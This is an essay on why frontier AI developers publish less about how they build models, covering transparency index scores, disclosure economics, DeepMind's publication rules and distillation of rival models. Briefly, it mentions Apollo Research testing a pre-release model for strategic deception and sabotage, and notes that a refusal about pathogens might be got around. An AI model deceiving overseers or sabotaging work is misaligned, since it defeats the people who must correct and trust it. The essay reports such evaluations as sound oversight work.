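# Why frontier AI developers publish less, and what disclosure mandates achieve

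## What AI developers disclose, and to whom

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They hold nearly all the first-hand knowledge about those models, including what data went into them, how much computing power the training took, how they behaved in safety tests, and what went wrong after release. Outsiders rely on what the companies choose to disclose or are required to disclose by law. Transparency is how much a company tells outsiders about its models and practices.

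Over the past several years, frontier developers have published less about how they build models and more about the risks the models pose. Governments have begun to respond with disclosure mandates, which require developers to give specified information to the public or a regulator, either as a legal duty or as a condition of market access. California and the European Union both have such laws for advanced AI. Whether a mandate helps anyone catch a dangerous model or a false claim depends on which documents a company must produce, who reads them, and what those readers can do with them.

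### From open publication to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. This was close to normal practice in the field. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They gave the equations, named the public datasets, listed the training settings and linked to the code. They also described the hardware in enough detail for a reader to check how much computation the training took. The larger model took 300,000 training steps of one second each, on eight processors that the researchers rated at 9.5 trillion operations per second each. That comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which matches their results table.

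OpenAI was still writing in roughly this style three years later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the company's GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A table listed the five data sources and the weight of each, but two appeared only as "Books1" and "Books2", collections of books from the internet that the researchers did not identify. The researchers admitted that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI had already shown some caution in 2019, when it released GPT-2's model weights in stages out of concern about misuse.

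The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marked the main break with earlier disclosure practice. OpenAI revealed little about how it made GPT-4 beyond confirming that the model was a transformer, trained to predict the next token in a mix of public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute (the total amount of calculation), the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

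OpenAI gave those reasons in half a sentence and did not match either of them to any item on the list. A reader cannot tell whether the company withheld details of its dataset because rivals would copy it, because the information was dangerous, or for some third reason that it left out. OpenAI promised to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. So it had not ruled out telling people how it built GPT-4, but it would choose whom to tell.

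The report gives many numbers on other matters, including GPT-4's scores on more than thirty exams. It also shows that OpenAI forecast the model's performance from much smaller models by fitting a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute and L is the model's prediction error. But the chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and plots every other model as a fraction of it, so readers can see that the curve fits but not how much compute any model used. OpenAI also attached a long system card that describes risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and what it had done about them. It has since become common for the largest developers to disclose less about how they build their models and more about the risks.

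### Kinds of disclosure

| Kind | What it holds | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method and its experiments, ideally in enough detail to repeat | Repeat the work, find mistakes, build on it |
| Technical report | One model's design and test scores, in as much detail as the developer likes | Compare models; redo calculations where the inputs are there |
| System card | The tests, risks and safeguards for a model, published alongside it | See which dangers the developer looked for, and which it did not |
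| Safety framework | A standing policy on testing for catastrophic risk and on what to do at given thresholds | Compare later conduct with the policy; notice when the policy changes |
| Risk report | An argued assessment of how much danger the developer's current models pose | Attack the argument: weak premises, missing evidence |
| Model weights | The parameters of the trained model | Run, probe and modify the model without asking permission |
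| Code | Programs for training, running or testing the model | Rerun a test exactly, or, with enough money, the training |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Search for leaked test questions, copied works or hazardous material |

Developers describe their own work in papers, reports, cards and frameworks. Access to the weights, code and data lets outsiders examine the work itself and investigate questions that the developers never raised.

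Developers seldom release their models' code and training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that only IBM had released code that others could use to train and run its model. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of the same research by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that only IBM gave outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data.

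This limits what anyone can do with the documents. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but Wan and colleagues found only two that released the code and prompts outsiders would need to rerun those tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model that has seen the questions can score well by recalling the answers. For risk tests, IBM was again the only company whose evaluation others could reproduce.

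Safety frameworks have a different weakness, which is that a developer can set the standard and also judge whether its own model meets it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which accompanied a proprietary 2026 model, serves as both a system card and a risk report. In it, Meta assessed the model's chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks against its own framework and found the remaining risk acceptable. Readers can ask whether Meta followed its framework, but even if it did, the framework's standard for acceptable risk could still be wrong.

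### Openness and transparency

An AI model is open if its developer releases the weights, but a developer can do that and disclose very little else. People often use "open" and "transparent" as synonyms, and in AI policy this confusion does some harm.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Meta both released model weights in 2025. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 75% of the available points for describing the model, 20% for disclosures about risk, and none for data on how people used the models. OpenAI's o3, whose weights are closed, received no points for describing the model and 60% for risk. Stanford HAI noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Developers that release weights score higher on average, but IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs account for much of the difference.

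DeepSeek's 2026 V4 models are a partial exception. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek released them under the permissive MIT licence, with a technical paper that includes some details about training data, hardware and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). But DeepSeek's model card lists only two broad categories of data for the main phase of training, public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which hosts one of the V4 models, lists that model's training set as more than 10 trillion tokens and the collection method as "Undisclosed".

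Meta changed course twice. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta's move from open weights to the closed Muse Spark. Meta had released Llama 4's weights with little information about its risks, but it published a long report on Muse Spark's risks and withheld the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with Glimmer, a series it had distilled from Muse Spark while keeping the larger model proprietary.

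Which of those is better for scrutiny depends on where the danger lies. If it lies in the model, few disclosures are more useful than the weights, because a researcher can run tests the developer never ran, or remove the safeguards and see what the model does without them. But weights reveal nothing about the company, so an outsider needs documents or access to learn which tests it skipped, what its staff knew before release, how it uses stronger models internally and how many incidents its customers have reported.

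### Three audiences, three sources

Developers can disclose information to the public, to a regulator, or to a vetted third-party evaluator. Publication reaches the most people who might notice a problem, but also reaches rivals and attackers. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and punish false answers, though the public may never learn what the developer disclosed. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine its practices. They now see information that no published document contains.

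METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, offers the clearest example. It reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it received a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models in a pilot exercise around the same time. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem.

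OpenAI has also let outside groups test unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment that drew on pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, to examine strategic deception and sabotage.

However, the evaluator needs an invitation, and the public learns the results secondhand. METR stated in its pilot report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Trusting METR on this is probably reasonable, but readers can't check it themselves. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately rather than publicly.

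Disclosures also differ in what prompts them. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper voluntarily and could stop writing such papers whenever it liked. In 2023, outsiders could quote the company's 2015 statement about publishing, but they had no way to enforce it.

Outsiders can hold a developer to a more specific promise a little more easily. Google had publicly committed to releasing documentation with its models, and British lawmakers criticized the company when the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came out well after the model, according to Stanford HAI. Many promises go unkept without drawing such criticism. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding about 16 companies whose commitments to the Biden administration included protecting their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing on the subject.

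Disclosure required by law is the newest source of information about AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little that the public will see, so mandatory disclosures are not necessarily public.

### A test of outside scrutiny

A better test of disclosure than counting pages or documents is whether an outsider can find an error or danger the company did not announce, and whether the finding has any consequences. A company can publish a great deal that nobody can check.

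The GPT-3 paper disclosed enough about its training data for readers to check some of the figures with a calculator. For each data source, it listed the size, the share of the training mix, and how many times the model read through the source during training on 300 billion tokens. The figures for the filtered web crawl are consistent, since 60% of 300 billion is 180 billion, and dividing that by the source's 410 billion tokens gives the published 0.44. For WebText2, a collection of scraped web pages, 22% of 300 billion divided by 19 billion gives about 3.5, but the table lists 2.9, and rounding cannot explain the gap. The discrepancy is minor, but readers cannot look for a similar one in GPT-4's training data because OpenAI did not publish a comparable table.

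OpenAI reported in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench, a suite of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and that it had excluded the results. This disclosure was honest, but it was not outside scrutiny, because the company itself found the leak, announced it and decided how to handle it. Outsiders who suspected another leak could not search the training data for it.

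The second half of the test is harder to pass. The consequence might be a corrected document, a delayed release, a fine, or lost customers. METR's work on the Anthropic report partly passes. After its first review, METR issued an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and wrote that it expected the public version to reflect them. A revised risk report is a real but modest result, because a company can rewrite its argument without changing the model. The Gemini case, in which the fault was late paperwork, ended in criticism from legislators.

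The test misses one kind of benefit. A company that expects outsiders to check its claims may fix a problem before publishing, leaving nothing for them to find. Detecting that effect requires comparing companies, or years, with and without a duty to disclose. AI mandates are too recent to provide much of that evidence, but there are decades of it from drug trials and stock markets.

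## How much less developers publish

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. On this Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies averaged 37 points out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. These averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall because the researchers changed their questions, their list of companies and their way of gathering information over that period.

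### How the Index works

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, about each company and its flagship model. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its architecture, capabilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators covered who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company handles problems after release.

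Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for that edition. Seven wrote reports that addressed each indicator. The researchers wrote reports for six more from public documents and used an AI agent to look for material they had missed. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

Companies could contest their scores before publication. On average, they clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained almost 10 points. So the Index prompts some of the disclosure it measures, as its creators intended. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, hoped the scores would motivate companies "to improve their transparency".

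Every indicator has the same weight. A company earns as much for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for disclosing the compute of its final training run, which only IBM and the business software company Writer did. It can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The score is best read as a count of topics on which a company has given a reasonably specific answer, whether or not that answer is true.

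### Scores from 2023 to 2025

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The average for the four frontier developers in the table rose from 44.5 to about 52, then fell to about 38. Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points in a year, including all its upstream points.

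The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the highest in the Index's history. Wan and colleagues see this range as evidence that transparency is largely a company's choice, since nothing prevented IBM from disclosing almost everything. That seems right for the industry overall, but IBM is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would give up by disclosing as much. IBM put the cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 to $8 million. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most.

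Companies did worst on the upstream indicators, averaging 9 points out of 34. The most opaque topic was the properties of the training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. Companies earned 15% of the available points on this topic, and eight of the 13 earned none. The next most opaque topics were data on how people use the models (25%), compute (26%), the models' impact (29%) and the acquisition of training data (31%). Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training.

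No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. (The 2025 edition appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so some citations to Wan and colleagues give the later year.) Other evidence from 2026 suggests that little has improved. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, although Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high. Open developers are secretive about data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required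 by the standard definition of open-source AI.

### How much of the fall is real

Part of the 17-point drop in the average comes from a change in which companies were scored. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points in 2025. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points, to 49. Seven of the nine lost points, about 14 each on average, but gains of 31 points by IBM and 16 by Writer partly offset those losses.

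The questions also changed. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Many became harder. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Some became easier. For example, the researchers now asked for the five largest sources of each type of data rather than all of them.

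The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project. A company that writes its own report can disclose information that isn't public, and in 2025 the reports that researchers wrote scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Some of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, because the companies that wrote reports also scored higher, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that the researchers could check independently, such as whether a company had released its weights.

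The same effect inflated the rise in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement. But in 2023 the researchers had worked from public documents, and in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report. Companies disclosed new information in those reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures supplied about half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha. The disclosures were real, since the reports were public, but they were better evidence that companies would answer a university's questionnaire than that they had changed how they documented their models.

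The cleanest comparison is among Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new questions. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. If the new questions lowered each score by about 4 points, roughly 10 points of OpenAI's fall and 25 of Meta's remain unexplained. These figures are rough because the new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but like-for-like comparisons of individual answers also show losses.

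AI21 Labs told the researchers in 2024 that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10²³ operations, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave none of those figures for its new model, although its overall score remained far above the 25 points it had earned in 2023. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had earlier identified as Microsoft Azure. It also said less about enforcement. The GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned users, while the o3 card mentioned little more than the model's ability to refuse some image requests. Meta listed the harmful behaviours it considered when training Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

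Some of the losses that Wan and colleagues describe are less serious than others. Most people who follow the industry already knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres, whether or not the company disclosed it. Meta stopped giving the number of chips it used and instead gave the total hours they ran, which is arguably more useful for estimating compute. Wan and colleagues also present these cases as examples, without comparing them with the number of answers that improved.

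The Index started in October 2023, too late to capture the biggest change at OpenAI. The company had already published the GPT-4 report, which omitted a long list of details, yet in the first edition it ranked second among the six companies that every edition has scored. Its score has fallen since, but it was already low on the details of training.

### Fewer industry papers, or a smaller share?

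The share of papers at five leading AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 56,800 papers published at these conferences between 2014 and 2024 had an author working in industry. The model was right about 96% of the time in a sample of 160 papers that they checked by hand.

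A falling share need not mean fewer industry papers, because the conferences have grown quickly. They published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. Suppose that 30% of the 2021 papers, or about 1,985, had an industry author. The share in 2024 would have to be below 16.5% for the number of industry papers to be lower than in 2021. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number has declined, but the chart they cite shows only the share.

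*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar pattern in the funding acknowledgments of about 50,000 papers at ten conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. The five conferences in the other study grew by 18% from 2020 to 2022. If these ten grew at about the same rate, companies funded roughly as many papers in 2022 as in 2020.

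Both studies cover industry in general, so neither can show what happened at the few frontier developers. Acknowledgments probably miss a lot of in-house research, since employees have little reason to acknowledge their own employer as a funder. The funding data also end before the GPT-4 report.

Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are moving from conferences to preprints and their own websites, which are cheaper and faster. If so, part of the decline is a change of venue. A method on a company's website is still public, though it may not have been peer-reviewed.

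The papers that do reach conferences have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share providing code and using open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Since 2018, industry papers have tended to document their experiments at least as well as academic ones, although the difference over the whole period could be due to chance. One explanation they offer is that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. The conference record is consistent with frontier developers publishing less, but it can't establish that they do, because neither dataset includes papers that companies hold back, for instance under internal publication rules like Google DeepMind's.

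### From methods to risks

Frontier developers have most clearly cut back on disclosing how they build their models. Some now disclose more about risks, but others don't. The table below compares disclosure in these two areas, using topic scores from Wan and colleagues. The 30 indicators on building a model cover data, compute and basic facts such as size and architecture, and the other ten cover risks and the safeguards built into the model.

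| Developer and model (2025) | Building the model (of 30) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 7 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 10 | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had almost stopped describing how they built their models, but they disclosed a fair amount about risk. Google disclosed little about either. In 2025, Meta described how it built its models but disclosed little about risk, before changing its approach with Muse Spark.

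There are some signs that companies now disclose more about risk. In 2023, the researchers found every company opaque about risks and safeguards, so the 7 out of 10 for OpenAI and Anthropic looks like progress, though the indicators have changed. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of those disclosures. Anthropic and Meta went further in 2026 by publishing risk reports.

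Even so, only four companies in the 2025 edition, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked, and no company gave outsiders the means to repeat those tests.

More pages about risk can also mislead readers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can review research internally and publish only the favourable part, as tobacco companies did, and argues that outsiders can rarely detect this without internal records. System cards are open to the same problem, because a developer that ran ten tests and reported only the seven reassuring ones would produce a card that looked much like a complete one.

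Readers need some information about a developer's methods to interpret what it reports about risks, which makes it harder to accept disclosure of risks in place of methods. Someone worried about biological weapons may reasonably care more about a model's test results than its parameter count, but those results can be ambiguous. If a system card reports that a model failed to give useful help with a pathogen, the model may lack the knowledge because the developer removed the relevant science from the training data. It may also have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, in which case someone who gets around the refusal might still obtain it. A reader needs to know something about the training data to tell which is true, and in 2025 none of the four frontier developers adequately disclosed what subjects its data covered.

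## Competition: when publishing helps rivals

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" when it withheld the details of GPT-4. For competition to explain why frontier developers publish less, it has to outweigh the pressure to disclose. In economic theory, a company with good news about its product should want to prove it, and customers should treat silence as a bad sign.

### What silence should cost

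Economists call this argument unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He cannot misreport them, perhaps because buyers can check or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom showed that buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable data, so he does best by disclosing everything.

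Suppose that firms' products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, that only the firm knows its own quality, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 would rather prove its quality. Buyers would then know that the silent firms were between 0 and 0.5 and would pay them only 0.25. Firms above 0.25 would then disclose too, buyers would pay the remaining silent firms only 0.125, and so on until only the worst firm had nothing to gain by disclosing.

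This result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can tell when a firm is withholding something. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition by adding a cost of disclosure. That can be the expense of producing the information or a proprietary cost, which is the loss a company suffers when rivals use what it discloses. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version of the model. If disclosure costs c, a firm discloses only when its quality is above a threshold T, where

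T − c = average quality of firms below T.

When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. For example, if the cost is 0.1, a firm of quality 0.2 gets 0.2 minus the cost, or 0.1, if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the average of all firms between 0 and 0.2, which is also 0.1.

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that stay silent | Average quality of silent firms |
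|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If disclosing costs 0.5, even the best firm is left with only 0.5 afterward, and buyers will pay it the same amount if it discloses nothing.

The last column helps in interpreting a company's silence. Silence is strong evidence of poor quality when disclosure would do the company little harm. But if disclosure would do serious harm, good companies stay silent too, so readers can't infer quality from silence. OpenAI's refusal to describe GPT-4's training data is therefore weak evidence that something was wrong with the data.

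The model assumes that disclosure costs every firm the same, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. In practice the cost depends on what rivals can do with the information. News of great technical progress may discourage rivals, so a company has good reason to announce it. Publishing a training method, however, helps any rival that can use it. This fits the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI published dozens of exam scores but not the methods that produced them. It also helps explain why developers have been more willing to write about risks than about methods, since a competitor learns little about how to build a better model from reading that an existing one refused to help with a pathogen.

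Smith also points out that disclosure costs are a pure loss to firms as a group, because disclosure separates good firms from bad ones without raising the average price. If disclosure costs 0.1, 80% of firms disclose, so the average loss across all firms is 0.08. But a proprietary cost arises because someone else has learned something useful. The company counts its own loss and ignores what rivals and the public gain, which is the basic economic case for a mandate. The case against a mandate is that companies forced to share their discoveries may invest less in making them.

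### Why companies published anyway

Companies published their methods for years, so they must have benefited from it. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) collects several explanations from earlier work. Publishing helps a company recruit scientists, who care about their standing among other scientists. It can impress investors, customers and regulators. Doing research also makes a company better at using what universities discover.

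In AI, publishing had at least two further benefits. Outside researchers found mistakes and suggested improvements for free. When others adopted a company's design, it became a standard, so new tools and newly trained engineers suited the company's own systems.

Google got most of these benefits from its 2017 paper on the transformer, but the paper also shows how publishing can help rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* observes that most modern AI tools draw on Google's research, yet Google was late to capitalise on the transformer. OpenAI did the most to turn it into a popular product.

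When Google published the transformer, few companies were selling language models, so Google had little revenue to lose by publishing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a good training method could be worth a lot of money. Employees noticed the change. A former engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google" (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

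Rivals can also copy faster than they once could. Arora and colleagues quote Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, on two earlier inventions. Xerox had years to patent photocopying techniques because hardly anyone else was interested. When IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks. AI today is much closer to the superconductivity case, because several companies have the staff and chips to try a new idea as soon as they read about it.

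### What happened to corporate science

The best large-scale evidence that companies publish less when rivals use their work comes from outside AI. In a working paper, Arora and colleagues studied 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by these firms to 1.3 million patents. They counted citations to a firm's paper in its own patents as internal use and those in other firms' patents as spillovers to rivals, weighted by how much the two firms' product lines overlapped.

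Firms published more after their own patents had cited their papers, and less after rivals' patents had. A doubling of rivals' patent citations to a firm's papers was associated with roughly 5% fewer papers two years later. This probably understates the effect, because a promising field attracts both a firm and its rivals, so the firm's papers and its rivals' citations rise together. Arora and colleagues therefore used tax credits for research and development, which change how much rivals patent without making the science more or less promising. With this method, a doubling was associated with about 10% fewer papers. Firms' stock market values also rose with citations from their own patents and fell with citations from rivals' patents. About 0.6 citations from a firm's own patents offset the value lost to one rival citation.

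Rivals have also been using corporate science more. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that patents were as likely to cite a firm's own research as its rivals' in 1990, but twice as likely to cite rivals' by 2015. Over the whole period, the firms published about 60% fewer papers relative to sales. Arora and colleagues estimate that changes in who used the research could account for up to 40% of this fall, though they don't claim to have shown causation.

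That estimate looks too high. They appear to have multiplied the effect of a 1% rise in rivals' citations by 350, because the citation rate rose by about 350%. This shortcut works only for small changes. Compounding the effects instead gives 4.5^(−0.146) × 2.5^(0.083) ≈ 0.87, where the first term is the loss from rivals' use and the second is the gain from internal use. The number of papers would have fallen by 13%, between a fifth and a quarter of the actual decline. By this calculation, spillovers to rivals still matter, but most of the decline must have had other causes.

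The data end in 2015 and cover only manufacturers, so it is hard to say whether the effect is larger or smaller in AI. Arora and colleagues note that corporate publishing declined least in the life sciences, where patents give the strongest protection, and suggest that harmful spillovers may be rarer there. AI developers are probably more exposed to such spillovers, because a rival can use a published training method inside its own data centre, where the inventor can't detect the use or charge for it.

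Papers that the firm's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, while the rest received 0.1. The research most useful to a company is also the most useful to its competitors, so a company can protect much of its advantage by withholding a few papers, which would barely change its publication count. This fits Coakley and colleagues' guess that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an edge.

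### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind introduced rules of roughly this kind. The Financial Times first reported them in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some strategically important papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the lab was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini, Google's main AI model, look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.

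DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

A six-month delay is a compromise between publishing and secrecy. Zhu suggests in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that proprietary costs may fall over time, which would lower the threshold for disclosure. In the worked example, if waiting cut the cost from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of firms that stay silent would fall from 60% to 20%. Publishing a method six months late is much better for the public than never publishing it, though by then a new AI model may have replaced the one described.

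The reluctance to publish unflattering results is worse for outside scrutiny. Rivals can copy little from a paper showing that Gemini does badly at something, but customers and safety researchers can learn from it where the model fails. The unravelling argument fails here because outsiders don't know such a paper exists, so they can't penalise Google for hiding it. In Milgrom's model, buyers can detect that the salesman is withholding something. Smith describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which they can't, because some managers have no information to disclose. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news, and buyers give them the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders likewise can't distinguish a paper stuck in internal review from a study that nobody carried out.

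DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Financial Times sources cited by Sherwood News. Competition does not easily explain this, because publishing the research should have helped Google commercially. The company may have feared retaliation or wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

If researchers care about publishing, rules like these should make it harder to keep them. Nolan reports figures that seem to show this happening at DeepMind, from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided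 with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

This is weak evidence that the rules drove people away. The ratio starts almost two years before the Financial Times report, and two data points can't show whether the decline sped up when the rules changed. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their expected stock market listings. Zeki also relies on public information, so it may miss some people.

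Where the leavers went is also evidence against the theory. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed even less than Google about how they built their models. People looking mainly for scientific openness would not obviously choose OpenAI, though some of the leavers may have wanted to publish, and several well-known researchers founded their own companies.

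Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left in 2025, so a lab can evidently attract researchers while keeping its training methods secret. This may explain why the industry changed so quickly. When most labs published, a lab that stopped risked losing staff to the others. Once all the leading labs restrict publication, researchers have few places to go where they could publish more, so each lab loses less by being secretive.

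### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that publishes no papers can still help rivals a lot by selling access to its model. Rivals can use distillation, which means sending a model many questions, collecting the answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

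In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

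A model's chain of thought is often the most valuable thing to copy. When training examples include the reasoning as well as the answer, a student model can also learn how to reach the answer.

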